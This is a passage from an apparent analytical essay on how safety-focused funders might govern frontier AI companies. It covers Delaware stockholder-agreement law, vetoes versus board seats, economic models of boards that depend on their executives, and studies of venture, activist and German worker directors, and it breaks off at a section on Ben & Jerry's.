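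Less than six months later, Delaware changed the law. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* explains that the new section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise by contract to take or avoid specified actions, or to take them only with the approval of certain people or bodies. An AI company could apparently promise a safety-focused stockholder that it will not release certain models until an outside evaluator agrees. Zeberkiewicz (2024) writes in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* that the section also covers older contracts, except where a lawsuit was already under way.

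The statute deals with agreements between a company and its present or future stockholders, so it offers no obvious help to a donor without shares. A contract cannot override the charter or do anything that would be unlawful in the charter. Directors' fiduciary duties also still apply, and *NVCA Updates Model Legal Documents to Address Moelis Ruling* warns that they take precedence over conflicting terms in the revised templates. It advises investors to put any right they consider very important in the charter.

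On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 Moelis decision because the pension fund had waited too long, almost nine years, to sue. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* explains that the company could lawfully have adopted the same terms through its charter, so they were at most voidable, meaning that they stood unless someone challenged them in time. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid or rule on the substance of the new section. That section now matters more than the 2024 decision for most stockholders' contracts.

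Executives can use section 122(18) too. *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (2026) describes the contract of Joe Kiani, founder of the medical technology company Masimo. He could claim $35 million and stock units equal to about 5% of the company if he lost the chair or if control of the board changed. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery held that the contract fell under section 122(18) and that its terms required the dispute, including Masimo's claims of breached fiduciary duty, to be heard in California. The court did not decide whether Kiani should get the money. But a funder that has secured a board seat should still read the chief executive's contract, because a payment that large could deter the board from dismissing the executive.

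### A seat or a veto

A board seat gives a funder's director one vote on everything the board considers. A veto covers only the actions named in the document that grants it, but its holder can block those actions without anyone else's support. According to NVCA's notes, a funder that holds the veto as a stockholder can also generally use it in its own economic interest, which its director could not do. This freedom does not guarantee safety, because a funder short of money could agree to a dangerous release in exchange for a good price on its shares.

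The standard protective provisions would do little for safety. They cover mergers, new classes of stock, dividends, debt and similar threats to an investment, and a company could release a hazardous model without triggering any of them. But investors can also write a veto for a particular activity that worries them, such as the optional restriction on issuing cryptocurrency in NVCA's template. A safety-focused funder could do the same for models above a certain level of capability, or for any release after a failed evaluation. It would be difficult to describe the danger years in advance, in terms the company could not satisfy by changing the test.

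Enforcement is also harder than in a financial dispute. In a 2010 case cited in NVCA's notes, a company issued debt without an investor's required consent, and the court refused to cancel the debt because money could compensate the investor. Lawyers now add wording that makes any unapproved act void from the start, and later courts have respected similar wording. But a court cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The funder would need a court order before the release, so it would have to know about the release in advance.

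A director is well placed to find out, if colleagues and managers keep the board informed. The funder can also negotiate its own right to safety reports. Dearlove and Barrett recommend setting out such rights in a contract from the start and limiting how the stockholder may use what it learns. They also suggest that companies ask for a "fiduciary out", which would let the board stop sharing information once it decides that doing so is no longer in the company's interest. A safety-focused funder should resist that clause, or at least exclude evaluation results and security incidents from it, because the board would be most tempted to use it during a dispute over a release.

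For a danger the funder can define, a veto with guaranteed access to information is better than a single seat, because the other directors cannot outvote it. A seat is more useful for questions nobody foresaw. It is also more useful when the company needs to act, such as by paying for more safety research or replacing the chief executive, because a veto cannot make the company act.

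## Economic models of boards that depend on their executives

A director with a secure seat and a contractual right to safety reports still depends on executives, who know far more about the company than the board does, and on researchers, who can resign. Economists have modelled both kinds of dependence. Their models help to show which conditions weaken a board and which of those a safety-minded director could change, although they are heavily simplified and prove nothing about a particular AI company.

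### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make a decision from effective control over it. In the paper's model, a superior such as a board and a subordinate such as a management team can carry out one project or none. At first neither knows which projects are good, and each decides how hard to investigate. Each then learns either everything or nothing, and the probability of learning everything is E for the board and e for management. The board's favourite project is worth B to the board, while management's favourite is worth a fraction α of B to the board on average. A high α means the two sides want similar things.

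An informed board chooses its own favourite. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed management proposes, because some projects are disastrous and a board choosing blindly might pick one. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, the board can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose B is 10, α is 0.4 and management is informed 90% of the time. If the board is informed 20% of the time, it can expect 4.88, and management's choice prevails in 72% of cases. If the board is informed 60% of the time, its expected value rises to 7.44 and management's choice prevails in 36% of cases, although the board's legal powers are the same. These figures hold management's effort fixed. In the full model, managers investigate less under a more intrusive board because they expect it to overrule them.

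The board also loses real authority when it has too much to supervise, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. A board that first heard about a new AI model the day before its release would usually have to approve the release too.

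An uninformed board still has some power. In a variant of the model, one of the projects management might favour would leave the board worse off than doing nothing, and management can supply verifiable evidence. The board can then refuse to approve anything until that evidence rules out the harmful project. A safety-minded director could ask colleagues to adopt the same rule for releases and to accept only test results that outsiders can check. Enforcing the rule takes a majority or a veto, and the rule fails if nobody has a reliable test for the danger.

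### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may withhold information, since a better-informed superior overrules more often. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, apply a similar idea to directors, who both advise the chief executive and monitor them. (The final version of the paper appeared in 2007.)

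In the model, the chief executive always knows which group of projects deserves attention. With probability c, the board learns this only if the chief executive shares it. Directors have time to study only one group, so without that information their research is useless. If the chief executive shares it, the board gives better advice but is more likely to take over the decision. The chief executive dislikes losing the decision, partly because they want a different project from the board and partly because being in control is worth b to them.

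The board's independence, I, runs from 0 to 1, and a more independent board finds it less costly to monitor. The chief executive shares the information if

A ≥ I × v × (b − v),

where v is the uncertainty that remains after the board has given its advice, and A is the amount of uncertainty the advice removes. The right-hand side is the control the chief executive expects to lose by informing the board, less the benefit of having a better-informed board when it does take over. If b is larger than v, there may be a level of independence above which the chief executive tells the board nothing. In the model's arbitrary units, if A is 0.067, v is 0.016 and b is 8, that level is about 0.52. If b doubles to 16, it falls to about 0.26, so a chief executive who cares more about control will confide only in a friendlier board.

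Stockholders may therefore do better with a board that monitors less, especially when c is high. This is a serious argument against giving a seat to a known critic of the chief executive, because the chief executive might respond by discussing important matters outside the boardroom. But the model measures success by stockholders' returns, and the board that is best for stockholders may still ignore risks to the public.

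The result also depends on the chief executive controlling the information. Outside evaluators and direct access to safety staff would lower c, and a strict board loses nothing if it would have learned the information anyway. Adams and Ferreira rule out contracts that punish a chief executive for silence, arguing that busy directors may not know what to ask for. A safety-focused funder often does know and can require the information in its contract. The model also suggests separating advice from monitoring, as some European countries do with a management board and a supervisory board. An AI company could set up a safety committee that monitors but gives no strategic advice, leaving the chief executive free to consult other directors.

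### How success buys a friendlier board

A chief executive can also change who sits on the board. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the chief executive and the existing directors as negotiating over who fills vacancies. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able they seem compared with possible successors.

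Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe a model in which the board revises its opinion of the chief executive after seeing how the company performs. The board then either dismisses the chief executive or bargains with them over pay and new directors. Afterwards it decides whether to seek more evidence of the chief executive's ability, and it may dismiss them if the evidence is bad. A chief executive who has kept the job can only lose from this second check, so they want directors who are less likely to make it. The model assumes that the chief executive gets a benefit from the job that no contract can replace.

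A successful chief executive could ask for more money or for a friendlier board, and the directors concede more readily on the board. They already think they have about the right degree of independence, so they lose little from a small change, while every extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. For example, suppose the directors lose x² when independence changes by x, and x when pay rises by x. A change of 0.1 then means a loss of 0.01 for independence and 0.1 for pay. Repeated small concessions can still add up to a board that rarely challenges the chief executive.

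Some evidence supports the model. Adams and colleagues cite research that found boards were less independent when the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares, although another study found no link with length of service. *CEO-Board Dynamics*, which follows companies from 1920 to 2011, found that board independence rose when a new chief executive arrived and then fell over their tenure, particularly after good results. But the effect of tenure was small, so bargaining probably explains only part of how boards change.

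Founders of AI companies may have more bargaining power than most of the executives in those data. Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025) describes how Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, secured complete control of the board at her start-up. One investor called this a governance innovation because it stops investors from gaining control of the company as their directors accumulate on the board. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that founders in some AI financings have also cut back investors' vetoes, for example by letting investors block a sale only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money.

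A safety-minded director could thus keep a well-protected seat while sympathetic colleagues leave one by one and the chief executive influences who replaces them. The risk is greatest after a commercial success, which at an AI company may well come from a more capable and more dangerous model. The chief executive has a harder time influencing the choice if an outside body fills the seats, because the sitting directors cannot offer them in a bargain.

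### People can leave

Aghion and Tirole's basic model has no exit option, because the subordinate never does badly enough to want one. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore 1991, final version 1994) instead models an entrepreneur who borrows to finance a project and can quit at any time. "Inalienability" means that nobody can own another person's skills. If the entrepreneur quits, the investor can seize the project's assets but cannot make the entrepreneur work.

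Suppose the project earns 10 in each period and its assets are worth nothing without the entrepreneur. The entrepreneur can credibly promise to work for one period, keep 2 and pay the investor 8, because an unpaid investor can seize the whole 10. The entrepreneur can't credibly promise the same for two periods, because they can threaten to quit at the start of the second. Neither side can then earn anything without the other, so they settle on 5 each.

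If someone else could use the assets to earn 7, the investor would accept no less than 7, and the entrepreneur could get at most 3. Hart and Moore note that this alternative could involve hiring a new entrepreneur, and the 7 would then be what remains after paying the replacement. Having a replacement available helps the investor even if the original entrepreneur never leaves.

Hart and Moore assume that both sides know all the returns in advance and that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the project's assets. The second assumption is far from true of leading AI researchers, because rivals with their own computing power are eager to hire them. An AI company owns its code, its contracts for chips, and its model weights, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned. But if the people who know how to improve the model leave together, the board may be left controlling assets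 that quickly become outdated.

### When removing the chief executive pays

A simple inequality applies this to a board that is considering whether to dismiss its chief executive. Let G be what the mission gains if the dismissal holds, r the probability that the team leaves, and L what the mission loses if it does. Both G and L are measured against keeping the chief executive. Dismissal is worthwhile only if

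(1 − r) × G > r × L,

which is the same as r < G / (G + L). If G is 10 and L is 30, the board should go ahead only if it puts the chance of losing the team below 25%. At 10%, the expected result is a gain of 6. At 50%, it is a loss of 10.

The table starts with a 40% chance of departure and changes the circumstances. G is 10 throughout, and the other numbers are invented.

| Circumstances | r | L | Expected result | Highest r at which dismissal breaks even |
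|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 30 | −6 | 25% |
| A rival offers the whole team jobs | 80% | 30 | −22 | 25% |
| A respected successor is ready | 20% | 20 | +4 | 33% |
| The team would continue elsewhere without oversight | 40% | 60 | −18 | 14% |
| The team would continue elsewhere under similar oversight | 40% | 10 | +2 | 50% |

Directors who care about safety may disagree most about L. If the team would scatter and its work would slow, a director who thinks the technology is advancing too fast might put L near zero or even count the departure as a benefit. If the team would move together to a company with more money and a weaker board, the dismissal could leave the public less safe than before. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that when a company gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, companies without such restraints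 will rush to take it. That can also reduce G, because stopping a release at one company achieves less if another soon offers the same thing.

The inequality leaves out the board's option to back down. Suppose the board could reinstate the chief executive before anyone left, with a loss to the mission of 15 because the directors behind the dismissal would lose their seats. The break-even probability would then rise from 25% to 40%. But employees who expect the board to back down have more reason to threaten to leave, since they probably won't have to follow through. A board that plans to rely on reinstatement should therefore assume a higher r.

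Employees who would otherwise stay may also leave if they expect most of their colleagues to go. When staff sign a public letter, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, all employees can see at the same time what their colleagues intend, so the chance of a mass departure can jump within a day. A board that has already prepared an explanation and a successor can at least make its case before such a letter circulates.

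### Job offers, unvested shares and investors

A rival's offer matters most when it covers the whole team. A researcher who leaves alone gives up colleagues and computing power, and may need months to become productive again. An offer to hire everyone removes most of those drawbacks, especially if the rival already has access to the company's technology.

Companies usually pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them in stages and lose the unvested shares if they leave. Unvested shares normally discourage departures, but they can have the opposite effect in a dispute. An engineer with $4 million in unvested shares and an offer of $3 million in stock from a rival has a financial reason to stay. If dismissing the chief executive halves the company's value, the unvested shares are worth $2 million and the rival's offer becomes better. Reinstating the chief executive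 would restore the $4 million, so the engineer also has a reason to sign a letter demanding it.

A board can prepare a successor long before any dispute. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a strong potential replacement reduces the chief executive's bargaining power, and in Hart and Moore's, it limits how much an executive can extract by threatening to quit. The successor needs the trust of the senior researchers as well as the directors. This is hard to arrange discreetly, because the chief executive normally decides which colleagues get the experience and attention to become plausible replacements.

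Investors can influence both r and L. They can promise to keep funding the company under new leadership, which makes staying safer, or they can withhold the next round of funding and offer to back a new company started by the departing team. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that control over money, computing power and knowledge gives investors, large technology partners and founders influence that formal voting rights do not reflect. Venture capital funds, for instance, often pay in stages and can make the next payment harder to get. Weiss writes that even a director whose aims match the public's might give in if the start-up would otherwise fail. He adds that outsiders chosen for their commitment to the public interest may know less than founders about the product and its risks, which is the weakness in Aghion and Tirole's uninformed board.

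Weiss also suggests that, even if nobody leaves, founders who fear dismissal by mission-minded directors may put less time and effort into research. A safety advocate may accept slower research in general, but would object if the neglected work included safety.

In 2024 and 2025, Tesla's board faced an open threat from its chief executive, Elon Musk, who had said that he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about a quarter of the votes. In 2025 the board proposed a stock award that news reports valued at up to about $1 trillion if he met every target, and argued that it was needed to keep him. Stockholders approved it in November. We cannot know whether Musk would have left, but the award shows how much a board may offer a chief executive it considers irreplaceable. It offered him control as well as pay, because the shares would bring him votes. A safety-minded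 board could not easily do the same, because a chief executive with more votes would be even harder to overrule or dismiss the next time.

### Employees with a stake in profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments. In their account, a bidder who plans to run a company less scrupulously can make more profit and so offer more for its shares. Each small shareholder accepts the offer, knowing that one sale will not decide the outcome. Boards that want to avoid such a takeover pursue the extra profit themselves.

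OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their missions by limiting stockholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* contends that this left them exposed to "superstakeholders", such as employees and technology suppliers with large stakes in future profits. An employee whose shares are worth $5 million loses $1 million on paper if a delayed release cuts the company's value by a fifth. Such employees can pressure the board without votes because the company cannot easily replace them. The chapter concludes that a company trying to preserve its mission has to consider everyone it pays in equity.

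The argument explains why a board that outside investors cannot remove may still be unable to resist a demand for profit. But it may overstate how well pay predicts employees' behaviour. Some researchers join an AI company because they worry about the technology, and those who run the tests may see a danger before any director does. Employees with shares also have the same reason as other stockholders to fear an accident that would ruin the company.

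Staff have sometimes pushed a technology company to give up revenue. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. They objected to a military use rather than a technical hazard, and the contract was small for Google, so the case is weak evidence of how staff would react to a delay to their company's main product.

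Limiting what employees can earn would weaken their interest in profit, but Weiss warns that it would also make it harder to compete for talent. He argues that people with capped returns may become less willing to give up value today for a larger gain later, which strict safety standards can require. A board could instead ask senior researchers, before any dispute, which safety failures would make them leave. If enough of them would resign over an ignored evaluation, a chief executive who wants to release the model risks losing the team, which gives a safety-minded director some leverage that does not depend on votes.

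## What studies of investor and worker directors have measured

Too few safety advocates have sat on AI company boards to study statistically, but researchers have studied thousands of directors chosen by venture investors, activist funds and employees. Each represented a group with a particular interest, but their power to advance it differed greatly. Venture investors could often outvote the founders or refuse to fund the next round, while directors chosen by employees could usually do neither.

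### Venture investors

In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) traced the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with the forms that companies file with the securities regulator when they raise private money, which list the directors and mark the executives among them. They looked up the remaining directors by hand. The database alone was missing so many executives that using only its records changed who appeared to control the board in 49% of company-years.

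After the first funding round, executives, usually the founders, controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and neither side controlled the other 32%. After the second round, the typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who worked for neither side and could break a tie. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. The drop in founders' ownership after each round explained only part of this change. In listed companies, by contrast, boards tend to become less independent the longer a chief executive stays, as the previous section described.

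Investors' control depends heavily on how badly the company needs their money. Among start-ups that first raised venture capital in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round. For start-ups that first raised it in 2013, the figure was about 25%, and founders' control had almost doubled. Ewens and Malenko attribute this largely to the growing supply of private capital, and they found the same pattern when they compared regions where investors had more or less uninvested money. They also used Amazon's introduction of cloud computing in 2006 as a natural experiment. Internet start-ups no longer had to buy much hardware, so they needed less money to start, and investors became less likely to control their boards, relative to start-ups in less affected industries.

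Frontier AI companies need far more capital than any of these start-ups did. That should strengthen their largest investors, but not a safety-focused funder that supplies a small part of a funding round that many investors want to join.

Lerner (1995), in *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms*, found that venture investors held more board seats around the time a chief executive left, while the number of other outside directors stayed constant. He took this as a sign that venture investors monitor more closely when a company most needs it. The timing does not show whether they pushed the chief executive out or arrived to help find a successor, and they may often have done both. They were also more likely to hold seats at nearby companies, as one would expect if those are easier to oversee.

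A board majority lets investors initiate decisions as well as block them. Ewens and Malenko cite research by Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried on the sale of start-ups. When investors did not control the board, common stockholders were more likely to receive some money before the investors had collected everything their contracts promised. The investors could not approve a sale alone, so they sometimes had to pay for the other directors' support. A safety-focused funder without a board majority would also have to offer the other directors something in return for a delay, and it may have nothing they want.

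Venture contracts rarely transfer control of the board when something goes wrong. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 of them and found one that made board control depend on the company's financial performance and none that made it depend on anything non-financial. A safety-focused funder that wanted extra seats after a failed safety evaluation would therefore be asking for something that venture investors had almost never obtained.

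### The director who breaks the tie

An independent director on a start-up board can hold the deciding vote between the founders and the investors. Broughman (2010) observed that the usual theories of corporate governance cannot explain this arrangement because they concern companies with many scattered, passive stockholders. *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance* models it as something close to final-offer arbitration, in which each side makes a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of them. An extreme proposal will probably lose, so both sides have a reason to moderate their demands. If the investors want to sell the company immediately and the founder wants to wait four years, either might do better by proposing a sale next year than by insisting on its first choice. Founders and investors who expect fair treatment later are also more willing to commit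 their work and money at the start.

Broughman offered this as a theory, with descriptive figures from 54 start-ups, and the larger dataset fits it fairly well. When executives lost control of a board, control became shared 71% of the time instead of passing directly to the investors. Start-ups whose first investors had a record of replacing chief executives were 19% more likely to have an independent director with a deciding vote. Those whose investors had already backed the same founder or chief executive were less likely to have one, presumably because the two sides expected fewer disputes.

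A safety advocate who holds the tie-breaking seat on a board decides the vote only when founders and investors disagree. If both sides want to release a profitable model, the advocate loses by four votes to one on the typical five-person board. The seat might help more in a vote to dismiss the chief executive, because founders and investors often disagree about that, as they do about selling the company.

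Ewens and Malenko counted seats and did not observe how directors voted. They also treated all investors as allies. If a safety-focused funder and two commercial investors held three of five seats, they would classify the board as investor-controlled even if the three would never agree about a dangerous release. Companies in the sample were somewhat older than the average start-up, raised more money and were less likely to be in California. The data end in 2017.

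### Activist funds

An activist fund buys shares in a listed company and presses it to change, for example by cutting costs or selling a division. It can ask stockholders to elect its candidates to the board, but the company usually agrees to appoint some of them before a vote. In 2016 activists won 131 board seats in the United States, 95% of them through such settlements, according to figures quoted in *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* (Coffee, Jackson and colleagues, 2019). The paper covers 475 settlements from 2000 to 2015. On average a fund gained 1.76 seats, and in about 70% of cases at least one of the new directors was an employee of the fund.

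Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and Thomas Keusch studied earlier settlements, up to 2011. In that study, Coffee and colleagues report, 87% of the agreements added new directors, usually two, and some existing directors left in 41%. The agreements dealt with the make-up of the board but did not specify how the company should run its business. Bebchuk and his colleagues saw this as an efficient way to leave later decisions open. Coffee and colleagues explain it more simply: directors are not allowed to promise in advance how they will vote.

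Yet chief executives often left after these small groups of directors joined the board. About 3% of the agreements in the Bebchuk study provided for the chief executive to leave, but 18.6% of chief executives were gone within a year. The consultancy FTI later reported that 34% of chief executives left within one year of activists' nominees joining the board, and 55% within two. The investment bank Lazard estimated that since 2013, 23% of chief executives at companies targeted by activists had left per year, compared with 12% at other companies.

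Some of this difference would have existed without the funds, because activists tend to choose companies that are performing badly, and those companies replace their leaders more often anyway. But the nominees probably have some influence too, especially as chief executives have good reason to fear them. If management refuses to settle, it risks a public vote. Activists won only 38% of those votes in 2016, but a chief executive who loses one could also lose their job.

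In 2017, the fund Mantle Ridge placed four people on the board of the railway company CSX, including a new chief executive, Hunter Harrison, though it owned less than 5% of the company. Harrison had given up pay and benefits at his previous employer to take the job, and Mantle Ridge had compensated him. CSX's stockholders then voted on whether the company should repay the fund $84 million. Harrison had indicated that he would resign if they refused, and his departure might have wiped out the gain in the share price since his arrival. The stockholders approved the payment by a wide margin.

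The fund succeeded because other stockholders expected to make money from its plan. A safety-focused funder that wanted to delay a product could not make the same threat, because it would be asking them to accept a loss, at least in the short term. It might win more support after an accident, when stockholders can see what poor safety costs.

Activists' board seats are also a poor model of lasting oversight. Funds typically sell their shares after about a year. In settlements that disclosed how long the fund had promised not to start another contest, the period covered about one and a half annual meetings on average. A fund that wants a company to sell a division can leave once that happens, but a safety advocate would need to be on the board for every new model.

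There is some evidence that activists' nominees affect people other than stockholders. The Strategic Management Society's *Activist board members can be a boon for shareholders* describes a study by Brian Connelly, Mark DesJardine, Wei Shi and Zhihui Sun that linked these directors to more short-term thinking by managers and more reports of harm to the company's other stakeholders. If the link is causal, a few outside nominees can change how a company treats the public. In this case they seem to have changed it for the worse because that served their sponsors' interests.

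### Leaks after a fund's nominee arrives

A company may object that a funder's nominee to its board will leak secrets. Coffee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for this concern. They could not observe conversations between directors and funds, so they checked share prices for signs that someone had traded on news before the company announced it.

Listed American companies must disclose many important events on a form called an 8-K, generally within four business days. The study compared how far the share price moved before the filing with how far it had moved by the end of the filing day, starting from its level five days earlier. Suppose a share costs $20 at the start, $23 the day before the filing and $25 on the day itself. It has gained $3 of the eventual $5, so leakage is about 60%. (The study used logarithms of the price changes, which give a slightly different figure.)

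The researchers then compared filings from roughly four months before and after a fund's nominee gained access to the boardroom. They left out the three weeks on either side to keep news of the settlement from distorting the result. They matched the companies with similar ones in the same industry that had not settled with an activist. In their main test, leakage rose by 7.5 percentage points more at companies with a new nominee than at the matched companies.

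The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, 25 to 27 points, from an alternative test that excludes every filing where the price first moved the wrong way or went too far and came back. Such movements are common because share prices are noisy. The 7.5-point estimate includes those filings and gives less weight to filings where the price barely changed. This is the standard method in finance, so the 7.5-point estimate is probably the better guide.

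Activists' campaigns could produce rumours even if nobody joins the board. To check this, the researchers compared the companies with others that activists had targeted but not settled with, and still found an 11-point rise in leakage. At the companies that settled, leakage was about 67% between the fund's announcement of its stake and its nominee's arrival, and about 5 points higher afterwards. These checks make it more likely that the new directors were the source. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers extended the comparison to a full year on each side.

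Safety-focused funders would especially like to know whether they can prevent leaks by choosing a director from outside their own staff or accepting strict confidentiality rules. Coffee and colleagues attribute the rise in leaks to funds that appointed their own employees, but their data give little support for this.

| Increase in leakage, in percentage points | Main test | Alternative test | Compared with other activist targets |
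|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's employee among the new directors | 7.6 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| No fund employee | 7.3 | 29.1 | 11.0 |
| No explicit rule on sharing information | 11.1 | 49.9 | 10.1 |
| Explicit rule on sharing information | 6.3 | 4.5 | 14.3 |

Employees and outsiders had almost the same estimated effect in the main test. Only the employees' result was statistically significant, but there were more than twice as many settlements with an employee, which makes an effect easier to detect. Confidentiality rules look very effective in the alternative test, but ineffective or even counterproductive when the comparison is with other activist targets. The researchers do not claim that the rules prevent leaks. Funds that intend to keep information private may be more willing to agree to them.

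Stock market investors seemed to prefer new directors who didn't work for the fund. In the five days around the announcement of a settlement, share prices rose by 4.2% more than expected if none of the new directors worked for the fund, and by 1.95% if one did.

Hedge funds profit from early access to news that affects share prices, and their employees know many other people who could profit from it too. A grantmaker that does not trade has no such motive, and an unlisted AI company has no public share price to trade on. The leakage study is therefore weak evidence about whether a safety advocate would pass a company's technical secrets to a rival or warn outsiders about a failed evaluation. A company can still cite the study when negotiating the legal limits on what a director may share, and a funder would struggle to produce better evidence of its own.

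### Workers with a third of the seats

German law has long given workers seats on the supervisory boards of many companies. The supervisory board appoints, pays and can dismiss the members of the executive board, which runs the company. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the chair, who generally represents the stockholders, can break ties. At smaller companies that fall under the rules, workers elect one-third, so on a board of nine, their three directors need two of the stockholders' six to win a vote.

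Until 1994, German stock corporations of any size, apart from some family-owned ones, had to reserve a third of their supervisory board seats for workers. A last-minute political compromise then ended the requirement for corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their worker directors. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared corporations founded within two years of the change. These were nearly the same age and operated in the same economy, but the law required worker directors at some and ruled them out at most of the others. As a check, the researchers also looked at limited liability companies founded in the same years, whose rules had not changed.

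This is probably the best evidence on what a minority of directors with a different goal can achieve. It is much stronger than comparing companies that chose to have such directors with companies that did not.

Worker directors raised wages very little, if at all. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, or €160 to €920 a year for someone earning €40,000. In the simplest comparisons, the researchers could rule out an effect above 4%, or €1,600. They also did not find that workers received a larger share of the company's income, or that wages rose more when the company became more productive.

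Worker directors didn't seem to harm the companies either. Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had, if anything, more buildings and machinery, although economists had argued that owners would invest less if they expected workers to claim part of the return. Value added per employee was 2% to 8% higher, and profits were about the same. A safety advocate can use these results to answer executives who fear that a director with other priorities will drive investors away. But executives could reply that the worker directors did little damage because they had little influence.

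Several explanations fit the lack of a wage effect. Worker directors may have lost whenever workers' interests conflicted with stockholders'. Or they may have had little left to gain, because German unions already negotiate wages for whole industries and elected works councils represent employees at each site. They may also have secured benefits that the study did not measure, such as earlier warning of closures. Worker directors who also sit on a works council have told interviewers that the board seat gives them an information advantage.

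Worker directors may have more influence when they hold more votes. In 1951 Germany gave workers half the board seats in coal, iron and steel, and Jan Svejnar found that wages there rose by about 6% relative to other industries. He used average wages for whole industries, so something else that happened to coal and steel could explain the difference. Later research on the 1976 law, which gave workers half the seats but left the deciding vote with the stockholders' chair, found only small effects on labour costs.

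Nordic countries also reserve a minority of board seats for workers at many companies, and studies there have found similar results. Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that Norwegian employees earned more at companies with worker directors, but mainly because those companies were larger and more often unionised. Jarkko Harju, working with Jäger and Schoefer, studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees of larger companies a right to representation. They found at most small improvements in pay and working conditions, and no change in how often people quit.

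Most of the corporations in the German study had fewer than 500 employees and were not listed on a stock exchange. The results are also averages over many years. A board could leave wages unchanged in every ordinary year and still prevent one disastrous decision, which a study of average pay would not detect.

### How often boards oppose management

German supervisory boards often vote unanimously, even when workers sit on them, according to practitioners' accounts cited by Jäger and colleagues. The worker directors may have given in, or executives may have changed their proposals before the vote to win the workers' support.

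Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013) read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The boards went against the chief executive on only a few per cent of the issues they discussed, and management nearly always gave them a single option. But at most meetings the directors did at least one thing beyond voting with the chief executive, such as asking for more information or proposing a step of their own.

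For a safety advocate, being given only one option may be a greater problem than how rarely directors dissent. Directors who receive one plan for releasing a model can approve it or reject it and cause a crisis, and most will approve it. A director who persuades management to add a three-month delay and a limited release to the options may change the outcome without winning a contested vote. Statistics on dissent would not include this kind of success, or directors who stopped objecting because they always lost.

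Minutes are also an imperfect record, because they leave out phone calls between meetings and because people who know that lawyers may read them choose their words carefully. A government with a large stake also has regulators and budgets, so executives may have more reason to listen to its directors than to directors appointed by a donor.

### Whom a safety advocate most resembles

The power to replace a chief executive seems to come from controlling the board or credibly threatening to win control of it. Late-stage venture investors control the board and activist funds can often make that threat, but German worker directors can do neither. The table compares the usual positions of these three groups with that of a safety-focused funder that has nominated one director.

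| | Seats | Money | Replacing the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | Two of five after the second round, usually control by the fourth | Can refuse to fund the next round | Can do it alone once they control the board |
| Activist funds | Just under two on average | Can sell their shares | Need allies, but can threaten a stockholder vote |
| German worker directors | A third | None, though unions can call strikes | Need stockholders' directors |
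| Safety-focused funder | One | Little once it has paid, if others will invest | Needs most of the board |

On these measures, the funder's nominee looks most like a worker director. Both are in the minority, want the company to consider something other than its share price, and can't easily punish it by taking money away. If the German results apply to frontier AI companies, one safety-minded director, or even a third of the board, would rarely change a decision that executives and stockholders agreed on.

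Safety advocates are weaker than German workers in some ways. The law guarantees workers their seats, while a funder's seat depends on a contract or on the goodwill of the other directors. Worker directors also hear about problems from their coworkers, who could stop work if the company ignored them. A funder's nominee may not know anyone below the executive team, and the company's employees may want a release to go ahead because they own shares.

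In other respects, a safety advocate may gain more from a board seat than German workers did. German unions already bargained over pay, so worker directors could add only what the unions had missed. An AI company may have no outside body negotiating with it over safety, so one informed director could make a larger difference. Safety is also more compatible with profit than higher wages are, because a pay rise takes money from stockholders immediately, while a delay that prevents a serious accident might save them money.

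The comparison with worker directors does not apply when safety advocates choose most of the board. Anthropic's Trust has the votes of a late-stage venture investor but not the money, and none of these studies covers that combination.

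## Ben & Jerry's: a board with a contractual right to protect a social mission

Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, has tried something close to this combination. From 2000 until January 2026, most of its directors owned no part of the company. They chose their own successors, and a contract with the owner made them responsible for the company's social mission.

### The 2000 agreement

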